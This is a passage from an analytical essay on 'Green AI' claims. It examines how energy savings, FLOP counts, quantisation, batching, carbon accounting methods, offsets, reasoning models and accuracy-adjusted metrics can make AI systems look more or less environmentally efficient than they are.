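saving = (288.88 − 25.11) ÷ 288.88 ≈ 91%

Verdecchia and colleagues do not show how they arrived at 115%, but the figure has the same digits as 11.50, so they probably misread the ratio as a percentage.

The true saving of 91% is also less impressive than it sounds. It applies to LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Simplifying the network lowered its accuracy from 99.10% to 97.26%, roughly tripling its errors, though further training brought accuracy back to 99.01%. By Zhang's figures, the same technique saved 44% on CaffeNet, the largest network tested, and only 17% on another. According to their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues calculated energy use with a model of the hardware rather than measuring it on a real chip.

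The absolute saving is tiny. At 264 microjoules per image, LeNet5 would have to classify about 14 billion images to save one kilowatt-hour. Zhang and colleagues wanted neural networks to run on phones and other small devices, where battery life matters, so this is not a criticism of their work. Their paper came out a year before the term "Green AI", and Verdecchia and colleagues later counted it as an example.

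Percentages above 100 can also be correct if efficiency means the work done per unit of energy. If a system goes from 100 queries per kilowatt-hour to 215, its efficiency rises by 115% while its energy use per query falls by 53%. Nisar and colleagues list "50–160% energy efficiency" as the benefit of hyperparameter tuning in one study, but do not define the figure. A saving in energy cannot be 160%. If 160% means extra work per unit of energy, the saving is about 62%. Nisar and colleagues complain that other papers reported percentage improvements without explaining the calculation, which leaves readers unable to tell which meaning applies.

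### More recent reviews

Verdecchia and colleagues searched the literature a few months before ChatGPT's release, and more recent reviews cover some of the research on large language models. Nisar and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 2017 to 2024. Although they accepted only studies with original experiments or analysis of AI's energy consumption and environmental impact, 13 of the 75 reported no energy-related measure. Only 23 included carbon emissions or carbon intensity, 7 included PUE, and 18 dealt with efficiency at inference.

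Carbon appears in 31% of the studies that Nisar and colleagues reviewed, compared with 20% of those that Verdecchia and colleagues reviewed. Researchers may be paying more attention to carbon, but the two teams used different rules to select studies, so the figures do not establish a trend. Nisar and colleagues also considered only software, so their review cannot show how often researchers study the emissions from making hardware and building data centres.

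Rojahn and Grum did include hardware. They divided the life of an AI system into five phases and 33 smaller stages, from sourcing materials to recycling, and checked which stages each of 43 articles covered. The articles covered the running of AI systems most, at an average of 39.5% of the stages in that phase, followed by hardware and infrastructure at 36.7%. They covered the end of a system's life least, at 17.1%. The hardware figure suggests a broader literature than the other reviews do.

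That hardware figure looks too high. One of the articles, by Lacoste and colleagues in 2019, presents an online calculator that estimates the emissions from training a model. Users enter the chip type, training hours, cloud provider and region. Rojahn and Grum counted the article as covering both "low-impact manufacturing" and "green logistics", although such a calculator deals with the electricity a chip uses, not its manufacture or delivery.

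Their nine definitions of Green AI are better evidence of narrowness. They classified only one as concerned with water and none with the materials in hardware. They also found 20 other articles that cited or applied the definition by Schwartz and colleagues without adding criteria.

### Other meanings of "Green AI"

Some writers use "Green AI" to mean something other than efficiency. *What Counts as Green AI?* (Frimpong, 2025) divides the discussion into three strands. Efficiency-driven work aims to reduce the computation AI uses and the carbon it emits, but tends to overlook mining and waste. Sustainability-driven work applies AI to environmental problems such as managing electricity grids, but often doesn't check whether the benefits outweigh the harm AI causes. Critical-ecological work examines who suffers that harm, including people near cobalt mines and in places short of water, but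 seldom provides figures engineers can use.

Hershcovich and colleagues draw on all three strands. They want researchers to report efficiency properly and to mention any environmental benefits of their work. They also object that the debate leaves out ideas such as reciprocity with the environment, which they take from indigenous thought. Frimpong does not count how many papers belong to each strand. Reviews of "Green AI" cannot provide these counts either if they exclude studies that use AI to solve environmental problems, as the one by Verdecchia and colleagues does.

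A broader definition of Green AI is not necessarily stricter. Rojahn and Grum want Green AI to cover energy, emissions, water and materials over a system's whole life, with measured evidence and stated uncertainty. Under their definition, developers should also maximise AI's "positive environmental impacts", and the examples include faster work, better products and lower production costs. None of these is an environmental benefit in itself. A company could meet that part of the definition by using AI to produce more goods more cheaply, even if this increased its emissions.

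Nisar and colleagues found that several papers proposing new "green" techniques relied on training time or the number of floating-point operations instead of measuring energy. Those papers cannot show even that a technique saves energy unless those measures reliably track electricity use.

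## From fewer operations to less energy and less carbon

Operation counts, running time and model size are only rough guides to electricity use, because a chip uses energy for more than arithmetic. It also uses energy to fetch numbers from memory. A GPU draws some power whenever it is on. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this static power, as opposed to dynamic power, which rises with the chip's activity. A GPU with 60% of its computing units busy draws as much static power as a fully busy one, so low utilisation raises the energy needed for each piece of work.

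Suppose training a model takes 1,000 kWh, of which arithmetic uses 250 kWh and memory traffic and static power use the other 750. The developers find a design that needs 40% fewer FLOPs but takes just as long and moves just as much data. Arithmetic now uses 150 kWh and everything else still uses 750, so the total falls by 10%, to 900 kWh.

Pruning, which removes a network's less useful parameters, can save less than that or nothing at all. GPUs multiply full tables of numbers efficiently, but pruning replaces some of those numbers with zeros. A program must then either multiply by the zeros or keep track of where the remaining numbers are. Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023) warn in *Efficiency is Not Enough* that these sparse operations can be so inefficient that a model with fewer FLOPs uses more energy. Pina and De Silva (2026) measured an extreme case in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements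 of Batch-Level Sharing*. They trained a network with a fixed mask that switched part of it off, making it equivalent to a narrower network. In their implementation, it used 11 times as much energy as a small network with no mask.

Running time reflects the static power a chip draws whenever it is on, but not the extra power it draws under a heavier load. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) switched language models to less precise number formats. Large models processed prompts up to ten times faster, but their energy use fell by a factor of four at most because the chip drew more power while running.

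### 423,624 image networks

Wright and colleagues make three objections to relying on efficiency and sum up the first as "Compute efficiency ≠ energy efficiency ≠ carbon efficiency". Their evidence comes from EC-NAS, an existing dataset of 423,624 convolutional networks, a common type of image-recognition model. It lists each network's number of parameters, training time and training energy.

Wright and colleagues compared networks by plotting training time against number of parameters, energy against parameters, and energy against training time. Networks of the same size differed widely in training time, and energy did not rise consistently with either size or time, so neither is a reliable substitute for measuring energy. They attribute this to design choices that change the amount of computation without depending on the number of parameters, such as extra steps that rescale the data or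 connections that carry it past a layer.

The charts are good evidence against using parameter counts to compare similar networks, but weaker evidence about FLOPs, which none of them shows. Wright and colleagues also do not say how strong the correlations are, and a measure that ranks many pairs of networks wrongly can still distinguish a small network from a huge one. On FLOPs, Hershcovich and colleagues report that Henderson and colleagues (2020) had already concluded that operation counts alone are inadequate for measuring energy or even running time.

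### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Language models handle text as word fragments called tokens. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the chip does many calculations with each number it fetches from memory. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. During this second stage, called decoding, much of the chip is often idle.

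In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on an H200, a recent data-centre GPU. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the GPU was active 97.9% of the time while it processed four prompts and produced the first token of each answer. When the answers were 128 tokens long, that fell to 56.9%, and to 28.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters. A technique that speeds up arithmetic helps little when the GPU is idle for much of the time.

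Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, reduces the amount of data to fetch but does not always save energy. Delavande and colleagues tested five number formats on seven open models and found that, in decoding, an 8-bit format often used two to three times as much energy per token as the 32-bit original, and a 4-bit format used about the same. The software had to unpack the compressed numbers before using them, which added many small steps, and the GPU drew about 120 watts even when idle between steps.

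That result depends on the software as well as the format. Chung and colleagues used a different 8-bit format, which newer GPUs can calculate with directly, and server software of the kind that commercial services run. They compared it with a 16-bit format at different batch sizes, meaning the number of requests the GPU handles together:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy |
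|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

The November 2026 review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* cites a much larger energy saving of up to 79% per token for 3-bit and 4-bit formats in one set-up. Quantisation can cut energy use by three quarters or double it, so a paper that calls it "green" needs to state the hardware, software and batch size.

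### More operations, less energy

Batching saves energy because the GPU can read the parameters once and use them for several requests. Chung and colleagues, who tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations, found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Each user's answer takes a little longer, which limits how large a service can make its batches.

Batching can also increase the number of operations. In its simplest form, the software pads short prompts with blank tokens to match the longest, and the GPU processes the padding too. Delavande and colleagues found that energy per output token fell steadily as batches grew, despite this extra work. A FLOP count would have wrongly suggested that it rose. When they measured energy per useful input token instead, it was lowest with two requests in a batch and almost 25% higher with sixteen.

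Delavande and colleagues then compared ways of serving the same 8-billion-parameter model. Handling requests one at a time used 0.12 watt-hours per request, and server software that batched them used 0.0096, about 12 times less. They report a hundredfold saving, to 0.0011 watt-hours, when requests arrived exactly 500 milliseconds apart. That figure is hard to believe, because a GPU idling at 120 watts uses about 0.017 watt-hours in half a second, 15 times the reported total for a request. Either the measurement left out most of the idle energy or the requests arrived faster than described. The twelvefold saving is more plausible, though few commercial services would use the one-at-a-time method it is measured against.

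Energy per token can also fall while the total rises. Vellaisamy and colleagues split the energy for a batch into a fixed part and a part that grows with the length of the answers:

energy = fixed energy + number of output tokens per answer × energy per step

In one test with 16 requests, lengthening each answer from 10 tokens to 512 cut energy per token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, because the fixed part of the energy use was divided among more tokens. The batch's total energy use rose from 1,190 joules to 5,930. A developer could truthfully report a 90% reduction in energy per token for a system that had used five times as much energy.

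### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore needs few operations per token for its size, but the whole model still has to be in memory.

Two research teams compared the same pair of models, OLMoE and Llama-3.2-1B. OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only about 1.3 billion for each token, so the two need a similar number of FLOPs. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) reports that OLMoE used about 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama on a Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that on an H200 it used 9.2 times as much for a single short request but only 1.6 times as much for a batch of 16 longer ones. Their software ran each expert as a separate calculation, which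 is slow when there is little work to do, so a well-run commercial service should come closer to the lower figure.

Mixture-of-experts models use less energy than ordinary models of the same total size. Chung and colleagues compared a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, with an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. The mixture-of-experts model needs roughly a tenth of the operations but used a little over a quarter of the energy. Pina and De Silva similarly found that when they changed how such a model chose its experts, the GPU read 25–31% fewer expert parameters but used only 12–18% less energy per token.

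In both cases the saving was real but smaller than the reduction in work suggested. FLOPs are most useful for comparing models of similar design that run on the same hardware and software under the same load. Few green claims are based on such comparisons, and anyone who has the hardware can measure the energy instead.

### From energy to emissions

The two formulas that Strubell and colleagues used combine into one:

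emissions = energy × PUE × carbon intensity

Here energy means the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The developers in the earlier example cut this from 1,000 kWh to 900. For simplicity, this calculation assumes a PUE of 1. If they trained the original model on a grid at 100 grams of CO2e per kWh, it emitted 100 kg. The new model would emit 90 kg on the same grid. If they train it in a region at 400 grams per kWh, perhaps because GPUs are cheaper to rent there, it emits 360 kg. That is 3.6 times the original model's emissions, even though the new design needs 40% fewer FLOPs and 10% less energy. The new model would emit more than the original did on any grid above about 111 grams per kWh.

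The time of day matters as well. Wright and colleagues plotted the hourly carbon intensity of electricity in Denmark, London and Edinburgh from 2019 to 2023. The averages were very different, and carbon intensity in each place varied widely and sometimes jumped. They then used readings taken every five minutes to calculate what training each of the 423,624 networks would have emitted in Denmark. The results varied greatly with the starting time and differed from estimates based on the yearly average. If carbon intensity ranges from 50 to 300 grams per kWh over a week, using the same 900 kWh emits 45 kg in the best hours and 270 kg in the worst.

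Developers can cut their calculated emissions by waiting for a windy night, but total emissions may not fall by as much. Carbon intensity is normally an average over all the power stations running at the time, but extra demand affects only those that can increase their output. If wind farms are already producing all they can, a gas plant may supply the extra electricity even when the average is low.

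### What the tracking tools count

Several free tools estimate a model's emissions. The online calculator by Lacoste and colleagues relies on what the user enters, while others run alongside the model and monitor the hardware. Carbontracker can predict the emissions of a training run in advance, so a researcher can stop it. CodeCarbon also suggests ways to reduce emissions. Hershcovich and colleagues advise against trusting such tools blindly. They cite a 2021 comparison by Bannour and colleagues, who tried several tools on one NLP task and found "substantial variation" because the tools make different assumptions.

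A calculator that uses only the type of chip and the number of hours has to assume how much power the chip drew. The H200 GPU that Vellaisamy and colleagues tested can draw up to 600 watts, but it averaged 273 watts when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote long answers and 170 watts with the 1-billion-parameter model. Assuming the maximum would overstate the GPU's energy use by a factor of 2.2 for the larger model and 3.5 for the smaller one.

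Tools that read power directly can still give incomplete or imprecise energy figures. Many take a reading at intervals, multiply it by the length of the interval and add up the results. *Computing Within Limits* (2024) describes a method like this that covers processors, GPUs and memory but leaves out data exchange, which also uses a significant amount of energy. On the H100 and H200, the power reading is an average over one second, but processing a short prompt may take 25 milliseconds, so Vellaisamy and colleagues used the GPU's running total of energy instead. In Delavande and colleagues' work, CodeCarbon measured the energy used by the GPU and the main processor but estimated the energy for memory with a rule of thumb.

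The system boundary, which defines what an energy account includes, can make as much difference. Chung and colleagues measured only GPUs, which they say account for 50–70% of a data centre's energy. On those figures, 100 kWh measured at the GPU corresponds to 143–200 kWh for the whole data centre. A model could therefore appear to use half as much energy in a paper that measures only GPUs as an identical model does in a paper that measures the whole data centre. Such differences matter less when a researcher compares two versions of a model using the same tool on the same machine.

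### Location-based and market-based accounting

Companies also have a choice of which carbon intensity to use. The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which publishes widely used rules for corporate emissions accounts, puts emissions from purchased electricity in a category called scope 2. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes two ways of calculating them. The location-based method uses the average intensity of the grid where the company operates. The market-based method uses the intensity of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Since 2015 the rules have required the location-based figure, and the market-based one as well where contract information exists.

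Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 MWh a year from a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kWh. Its location-based emissions are 400 tonnes. The owner then buys renewable energy certificates for 1,000 MWh. A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it produces, and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The data centre's market-based emissions fall to zero, although it still uses the same amount of electricity from the same grid. A company that publishes only the market-based figure can report falling emissions while its electricity use grows.

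Supporters of the market-based method argue that customers can choose whom they pay for electricity, even though they cannot choose which power station supplies their sockets. Many respondents to the GHG Protocol's consultation said the method should reflect what companies buy, without requiring a physical connection to the generator. Payments can also help finance new wind and solar farms, especially if a company signs a long contract before construction starts. The location-based method does not count this contribution.

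The main objection is that buying a certificate may change nothing except who can claim the electricity. A hydroelectric dam that has been running for 50 years will probably produce just as much whether or not a technology company buys its certificates. A Clean Air Task Force open letter about the rules (2026) cites "Creative accounting", a critique of the method by Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui (2018).

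The method can also leave some emissions unreported. For example, a grid might supply 500 MWh from a dam and 500 MWh from gas at 400 grams per kWh, for total emissions of 200 tonnes and an average of 200 grams per kWh. One company buys certificates for all the hydropower and reports zero. The remaining customers should then use the emissions intensity of the remaining electricity, called the residual mix, and report 200 tonnes. If they use the grid average instead, they report 100 tonnes, and nobody reports the other 100.

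Location-based figures can also fall without any saving in electricity. A company can move its computing to a cleaner grid, or its own grid can get cleaner. Some respondents wanted the accounts to reward companies for moving, while others doubted that moving led to real reductions. A data centre that moves next to a dam may use hydropower that would have gone to other customers, who may then get their electricity from a gas plant. Location-based figures are still better for comparing models, because operators can't lower them by buying certificates, which have no bearing on whether one model is more efficient than another.

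### Changing the rules

The GHG Protocol is revising these rules. At present a company can match certificates to its electricity use over a whole year, so it can count solar power generated in June against electricity used in December (OneStop ESG). GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* (2025) proposed that large organisations should match their use hour by hour, with certificates from generators that could plausibly deliver electricity to them. A data centre that uses 100 MWh by day and 100 MWh by night can now buy 200 MWh of solar certificates and call itself fully renewable. Under hourly matching, solar certificates could cover only the 100 MWh it uses by day. The proposal would also stop companies from using the grid average for electricity they have no certificates for, which would close the gap in the hydropower example.

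The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses. Only 22% of respondents, and only 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents feared that hourly matching would discourage companies from buying clean energy and would be hard to administer and audit. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so many respondents had an interest in the outcome. The GHG Protocol had said beforehand that the consultation was not a vote.

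According to the minutes of GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the board in charge of the standard considered a compromise in July 2026 that would create two market-based figures, each allowing different claims. One would reflect strict matching by time and place. The other would keep annual matching, to attract as much money as possible to renewable energy. A large majority of the board supported the idea in principle, but the board did not decide whether either figure would be compulsory. Energy Advice Hub reports that a further consultation is due in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard by the end of 2028.

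The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, Trellis reports. It will still require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Susan Wright, 2026).

### Offsets

A certificate concerns the source of electricity, while buying an offset means paying someone else to reduce emissions or remove carbon dioxide from the air, for example by planting trees. The developers whose model caused 360 kg of emissions could buy offsets for the same amount and call the model carbon neutral. They would still have used 900 kWh, and the power stations would still have emitted 360 kg.

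A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so paying for a reduction elsewhere makes sense if the reduction is real and costs less than cutting one's own emissions. It is hard to know whether the reduction is real, because the seller has to show that it would not have happened without the money, and trees that store the carbon can burn down later.

Hershcovich and colleagues object even to offsets that work. They argue that compensation, especially through tree planting, delays investment in cleaner technology. Citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Energy Agency, they say compensation should be reserved for sectors that are hard to decarbonise, after other technical solutions have been used. Computing is a poor candidate for offsetting because it runs on electricity, which wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear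 plants can already supply with low emissions. Developers can also choose a cleaner grid, train fewer versions of a model or use a smaller one before buying offsets.

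## Savings at one stage of a model's life and costs at another

Most green claims about a model concern a single training run or a single query, but developers try out designs before the final training run, and people may use the model for years afterwards. Wright and colleagues divide a model's life into development, which covers preparing data, choosing a model and training it, and deployment, which covers answering queries and retraining the model on new data. They argue that many methods advertised as efficient help at only one stage and may raise the model's total environmental impact.

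Whether training or use takes more energy depends on how much people use the model. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) compared the two for OLMo 2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. Emissions from use would match those of the final training run after about 1 billion requests if one arrived each second, or about 21 billion if the GPU could handle many together. Few research models reach such numbers, but a popular product might within months. Wright and colleagues cite work in which deployment accounted for as much as 90% of a model's lifetime computation.

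Inference took about three fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), as cited in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026). That share dates from before ChatGPT and may have changed a great deal, but outsiders can't easily update it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists ten companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

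### Which stage gets cheaper?

Wright and colleagues list common methods and the stage each one is meant to help. Some help only development. For example, a Bayesian hyperparameter search uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next, so developers need fewer training runs, but each query to the finished model takes as much energy as before. Three well-known methods do the opposite:

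| Method | Cheaper | Dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one | Deployment | Development, because someone has to train and run the large model first |
| Pruning | Deployment, if the hardware handles the pruned network well | Development, because developers train the full network first and often train it again after pruning |
| Architecture search for a particular chip | Deployment | Development, because the search tests many designs |

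Training a model with shorter, lower-precision numbers can save energy in development, while converting a finished model to them can save energy in deployment. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models that their developers had released in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The 8-bit versions used 27% less GPU energy on average and scored almost the same on tests. Yang and Armour kept the GPUs busy with many requests at once, and Chung and colleagues also found that 8-bit formats saved energy under those conditions.

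Developers can also move energy use from deployment to development by training a small model for much longer than usual. The extra training makes the small model good enough to replace a larger one that takes more energy to run.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a method adds D to the energy used in development and saves d on every query. After N queries it has saved N × d, so total energy falls only if N × d is greater than D:

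break-even number of queries = D ÷ d

If distilling a model takes 50,000 kWh and saves 0.1 watt-hours per query, the method breaks even after 500 million queries. A service with 2 million queries a day reaches that number in 250 days. If its developers replace the model after six months, they will have used more energy in total, even though every query used less. The same happens if they have to repeat the distillation every six months to keep up with new data, because each repeat uses another 50,000 kWh. Distillation takes less energy if the large model already exists for another purpose, since the developers then only have to run it and train the small one.

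The rule also works for emissions, but development and deployment may use electricity from different grids. If the developers distil the model on a grid that emits 100 grams of CO2e per kWh and run it on one that emits 400 grams, the emissions saved equal those from distillation after 125 million queries.

Figures that Morrison and colleagues collected allow a rough calculation for two of Meta's models. Training Llama 3.1 8B emitted 420 tonnes of CO2e, compared with 62 tonnes for the older and larger Llama 2 13B, a difference of 358 tonnes. When 2,400 requests arrived together, the newer model emitted 3.7 grams and the older one 11.3, a saving of about 0.0032 grams per request:

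358 tonnes ÷ 0.0032 grams ≈ 113 billion requests

At eight requests per second, the gap between the two models' emissions was smaller and the break-even point rose to about 286 billion. Meta's training figures assume the chips always drew full power, so the true numbers are probably lower. The extra training also made the newer model more capable, which the calculation does not account for.

### 284 tonnes or 3.2?

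Outsiders often have to guess D, and the best-known guess was far too high. In 2018 a program at Google trained about 15,000 candidate networks, abandoned most of them early, and found a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. Strubell and colleagues estimated that this search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, the largest of their estimates. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

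Strubell and colleagues had only published papers to work from. The Google paper gave a total of 979 million training steps, and they assumed that each step used the larger version of the Transformer on eight GPUs:

8 GPUs × 979 million steps × 0.00028 hours per step × 0.2855 pounds per GPU-hour ≈ 626,155 pounds

To save time and money, the Google team had actually searched with a smaller version of the Transformer and an eighth as much data per step, which fits on one GPU:

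1 GPU × 979 million steps × 0.00012 hours per step × 0.2855 pounds per GPU-hour ≈ 33,500 pounds, or 15.2 tonnes

This misunderstanding made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of almost five comes from differences in the chips and the data centre. Strubell and colleagues assumed ordinary GPUs in a data centre with a PUE of 1.58. Google used its TPU chips, which did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy, in a Georgia data centre with a PUE of 1.10. The Georgia electricity supply had a slightly higher carbon intensity than the US average, so cleaner electricity explains none of the difference.

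The factor of 88 therefore comes partly from a mistake and partly from the two teams estimating different things. Strubell and colleagues were estimating emissions for the search in an average US data centre, for which 15.2 tonnes is reasonable. The search that Google ran emitted 3.2 tonnes.

Patterson and colleagues had much better information. Their team included everyone who wrote the Google paper, and they knew the running time, the measured power of the chips and the data centre's PUE. They acknowledged that the necessary details were scattered across several sections of the Google paper, and they thanked Strubell for suggestions. Google had an interest in a lower figure, and outsiders can't check its power readings. However, anyone can check the larger of the two corrections, because the Google paper describes the smaller version used in the search.

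According to Patterson and colleagues, news reports added another error by presenting the estimate for the search as the footprint of training a single model. Developers can reuse the design that a search finds, so they don't need a new search for every model. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, describe a wider pattern in which developers disclose little, researchers publish their best estimates, and these turn into misinformation as others repeat them without the context. In this case the missing disclosure led to an inflated footprint, although people usually worry that it will hide one.

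Patterson and colleagues recommended that researchers measure and publish their own emissions. *Primer* (2021) did this for a later search, reporting emissions of 2.06 tonnes along with the chip time, PUE and carbon intensity used to calculate them.

The corrected figure of 3.2 tonnes also changes whether the search was worthwhile. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot whose training emitted 96 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimated that the ordinary Transformer would have emitted 48.5 tonnes more, so this one use saved 15 times what the search had emitted. That estimate may be too high. In their translation comparison, the Evolved Transformer needed 25% less energy, which would mean a saving of about 32 tonnes for Meena, or ten times the search's emissions. Both savings are larger than the search's corrected emissions but much smaller than the earlier figure of 284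 tonnes.

### What happens before the final run?

The Allen Institute for AI has published unusually full figures for its own models. In a 2025 paper, Morrison and colleagues reported that 813 development runs emitted 159 tonnes of CO2e and the final training runs emitted 312 tonnes, so development accounted for about a third of the combined total.

The institute's next family, Olmo 3, needed far more experiments. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give these estimates:

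| Part of the work | Emissions (tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|
| Development runs | 2,757 |
| Generating training data | 675 |
| Final training runs | 647 |
| Making the hardware | 172 |
| Total | 4,251 |

Generating data, which means using existing models to write training text for the new one, emitted more than all the final training runs combined. Reporting only the emissions from final training would understate the total by a factor of more than six.

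*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* presents development as having grown from about 50% of the total to 82%, measured in GPU hours. But the 50%, which comes from the 2025 paper, is development's emissions as a share of final training's, not of the total. As a share of the two combined, development's emissions rose from 34% to 81%, a steeper increase than the later paper suggests. The later paper attributes the increase to developers now training a model in several stages and having to experiment with each one. Development took 68.5% of the GPU hours for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and more than 91% for each of the later stages that adapt the model.

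One institute's practices may not be typical, but Morrison and colleagues cite a similar result for commercial developers. Denain and Wu estimated from financial disclosures that final training runs account for only 10–23% of what three major AI companies spend on computing for research and development. Spending should be roughly proportional to energy use if the companies use similar hardware for final training runs and the rest of their research and development.

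If the Olmo 3 team had halved the emissions of its final training runs and changed nothing else, its total emissions would have fallen by less than 8%. A technique that cut the emissions of every training run would reduce the total much more, as long as the team didn't run extra experiments as a result.

### Reasoning models and agents

Since late 2024, developers have released many reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working can run to thousands of tokens, and the GPU uses energy for each one. Several studies have compared their energy use with that of other models:

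- *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared models of similar size and found that the reasoning models used between 1.7 and 14.3 times as much energy.
- *EdgeReasoning* (2025) reports at least 20 times as much on small devices, along with accuracy more than 7% higher for models of similar size.
- Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated that energy rises roughly in line with the length of the output. A typical answer in their analysis had 300 tokens and a long reasoning answer 5,000, which implies about 17 times as much energy.

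Yang and Armour made the cleanest comparison, because they tested the same models on the same hardware with reasoning switched on and off. Across 44 pairs, reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, and the median change in score was a gain of 4.5 points. In eight pairs, the score fell. Combined with the results for number formats, this means a developer who switches to an 8-bit model and also turns on reasoning can expect to use about 2.7 times as much energy as before (0.73 × 3.7).

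Yang and Armour's average is probably too low for models with no limit on answer length. They cut off answers at a fixed limit of at most 32,000 tokens, and 17% of answers reached it with reasoning switched on. When they raised the limit for four models, scores in a mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, but the models used up to 6.1 times as much energy. The last part of a long answer also took two to five times as much energy per token as the first part, because a GPU can handle fewer long answers at once.

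Reasoning may be worth the energy when a mistake is expensive. On hard mathematics questions, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports much lower error rates for reasoning models, at 10 to 100 times the price per query. For many tasks, a model without reasoning would do nearly as well. In each of the three size classes that Yang and Armour tested, such a model came within five points of the highest score using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. In one comparison, a model without reasoning beat a reasoning model by two points with 27 times less energy.

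Reasoning models also take more energy to develop. For the larger Olmo 3 model, training after the shared stages used 98,464 kWh for the reasoning version, 17 times the 5,659 kWh for the ordinary one. Most of the reasoning version's energy at this stage went on generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The 98,464 kWh is only 6.5% of the energy for the final runs of the shared stages, so the total energy needed to build each version from scratch differs by much less.

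AI agents probably use even more energy per task, because they call a model repeatedly as they search, write code and check results. Morrison and colleagues expect agents to multiply the number of tokens in each training attempt, "potentially by orders of magnitude", but they did not measure the energy an agent uses. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.39 watt-hours for a typical query to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without reasoning. An agent that made 100 such calls to finish one task would use 39 watt-hours. Even if each call were 30% more efficient, the agent would still use far more energy per task than a chatbot that answers once.

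### Per token, per answer or per correct answer?

A model can look efficient in one unit and wasteful in another. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that energy per token can fall while total energy rises. Token counts are also a poor substitute for energy measurements. Yang and Armour found two models that wrote almost the same number of tokens in their tests, yet one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Overall, token counts put 18–24% of model pairs in the wrong order by energy use.

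Energy per answer also ignores whether the answer is right. A simple correction is to divide by the share of answers that are correct:

energy per correct answer = energy per answer ÷ accuracy

Yang and Armour found that models that solved at least 80% of the mathematics competition problems used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, partly because the models ran on different hardware.

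Farid, Towkee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, tested this correction with water. They gave small language models the titles and transcripts of 654 videos and asked whether each contained misinformation about mental health. Experts had already identified 113 that did. They estimated water use by multiplying each GPU's energy use by a fixed factor, so the models would rank the same way on energy. These are the results for the four models that used the same number format, with a last column calculated from their figures:

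| Model | Water per answer (mL) | Wrong answers | Water per correct answer (mL) | Water per misinformation video found (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.074 | 41.7% | 0.128 | 0.48 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.093 | 24.3% | 0.123 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.093 | 28.6% | 0.131 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.117 | 16.7% | 0.140 | 19.1 |

Gemma used the least water per answer, 20% less than Phi, but it was wrong so often that it used slightly more than Phi per correct answer. Farid and colleagues warn that an organisation could promote such a model as environmentally responsible and leave out its error rate. This would be the kind of narrow-attribute claim TerraChoice described, even if the water figure were accurate.

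Water per correct answer can also mislead. Qwen had the fewest wrong answers but found only 4 of the 113 misinformation videos. It answered "no" for almost every video, which was usually correct because most of the videos were harmless. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 82.7% of the time, almost as often as Qwen, and would have used practically no water.

The last column counts only the misinformation each model found, because finding it is the purpose of the task. Gemma again does best on that measure, with 101 of the 113 misinformation videos found. But it also flagged 261 of the 541 harmless videos, and none of the columns includes the work of checking those.

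## When cheaper computation is used more

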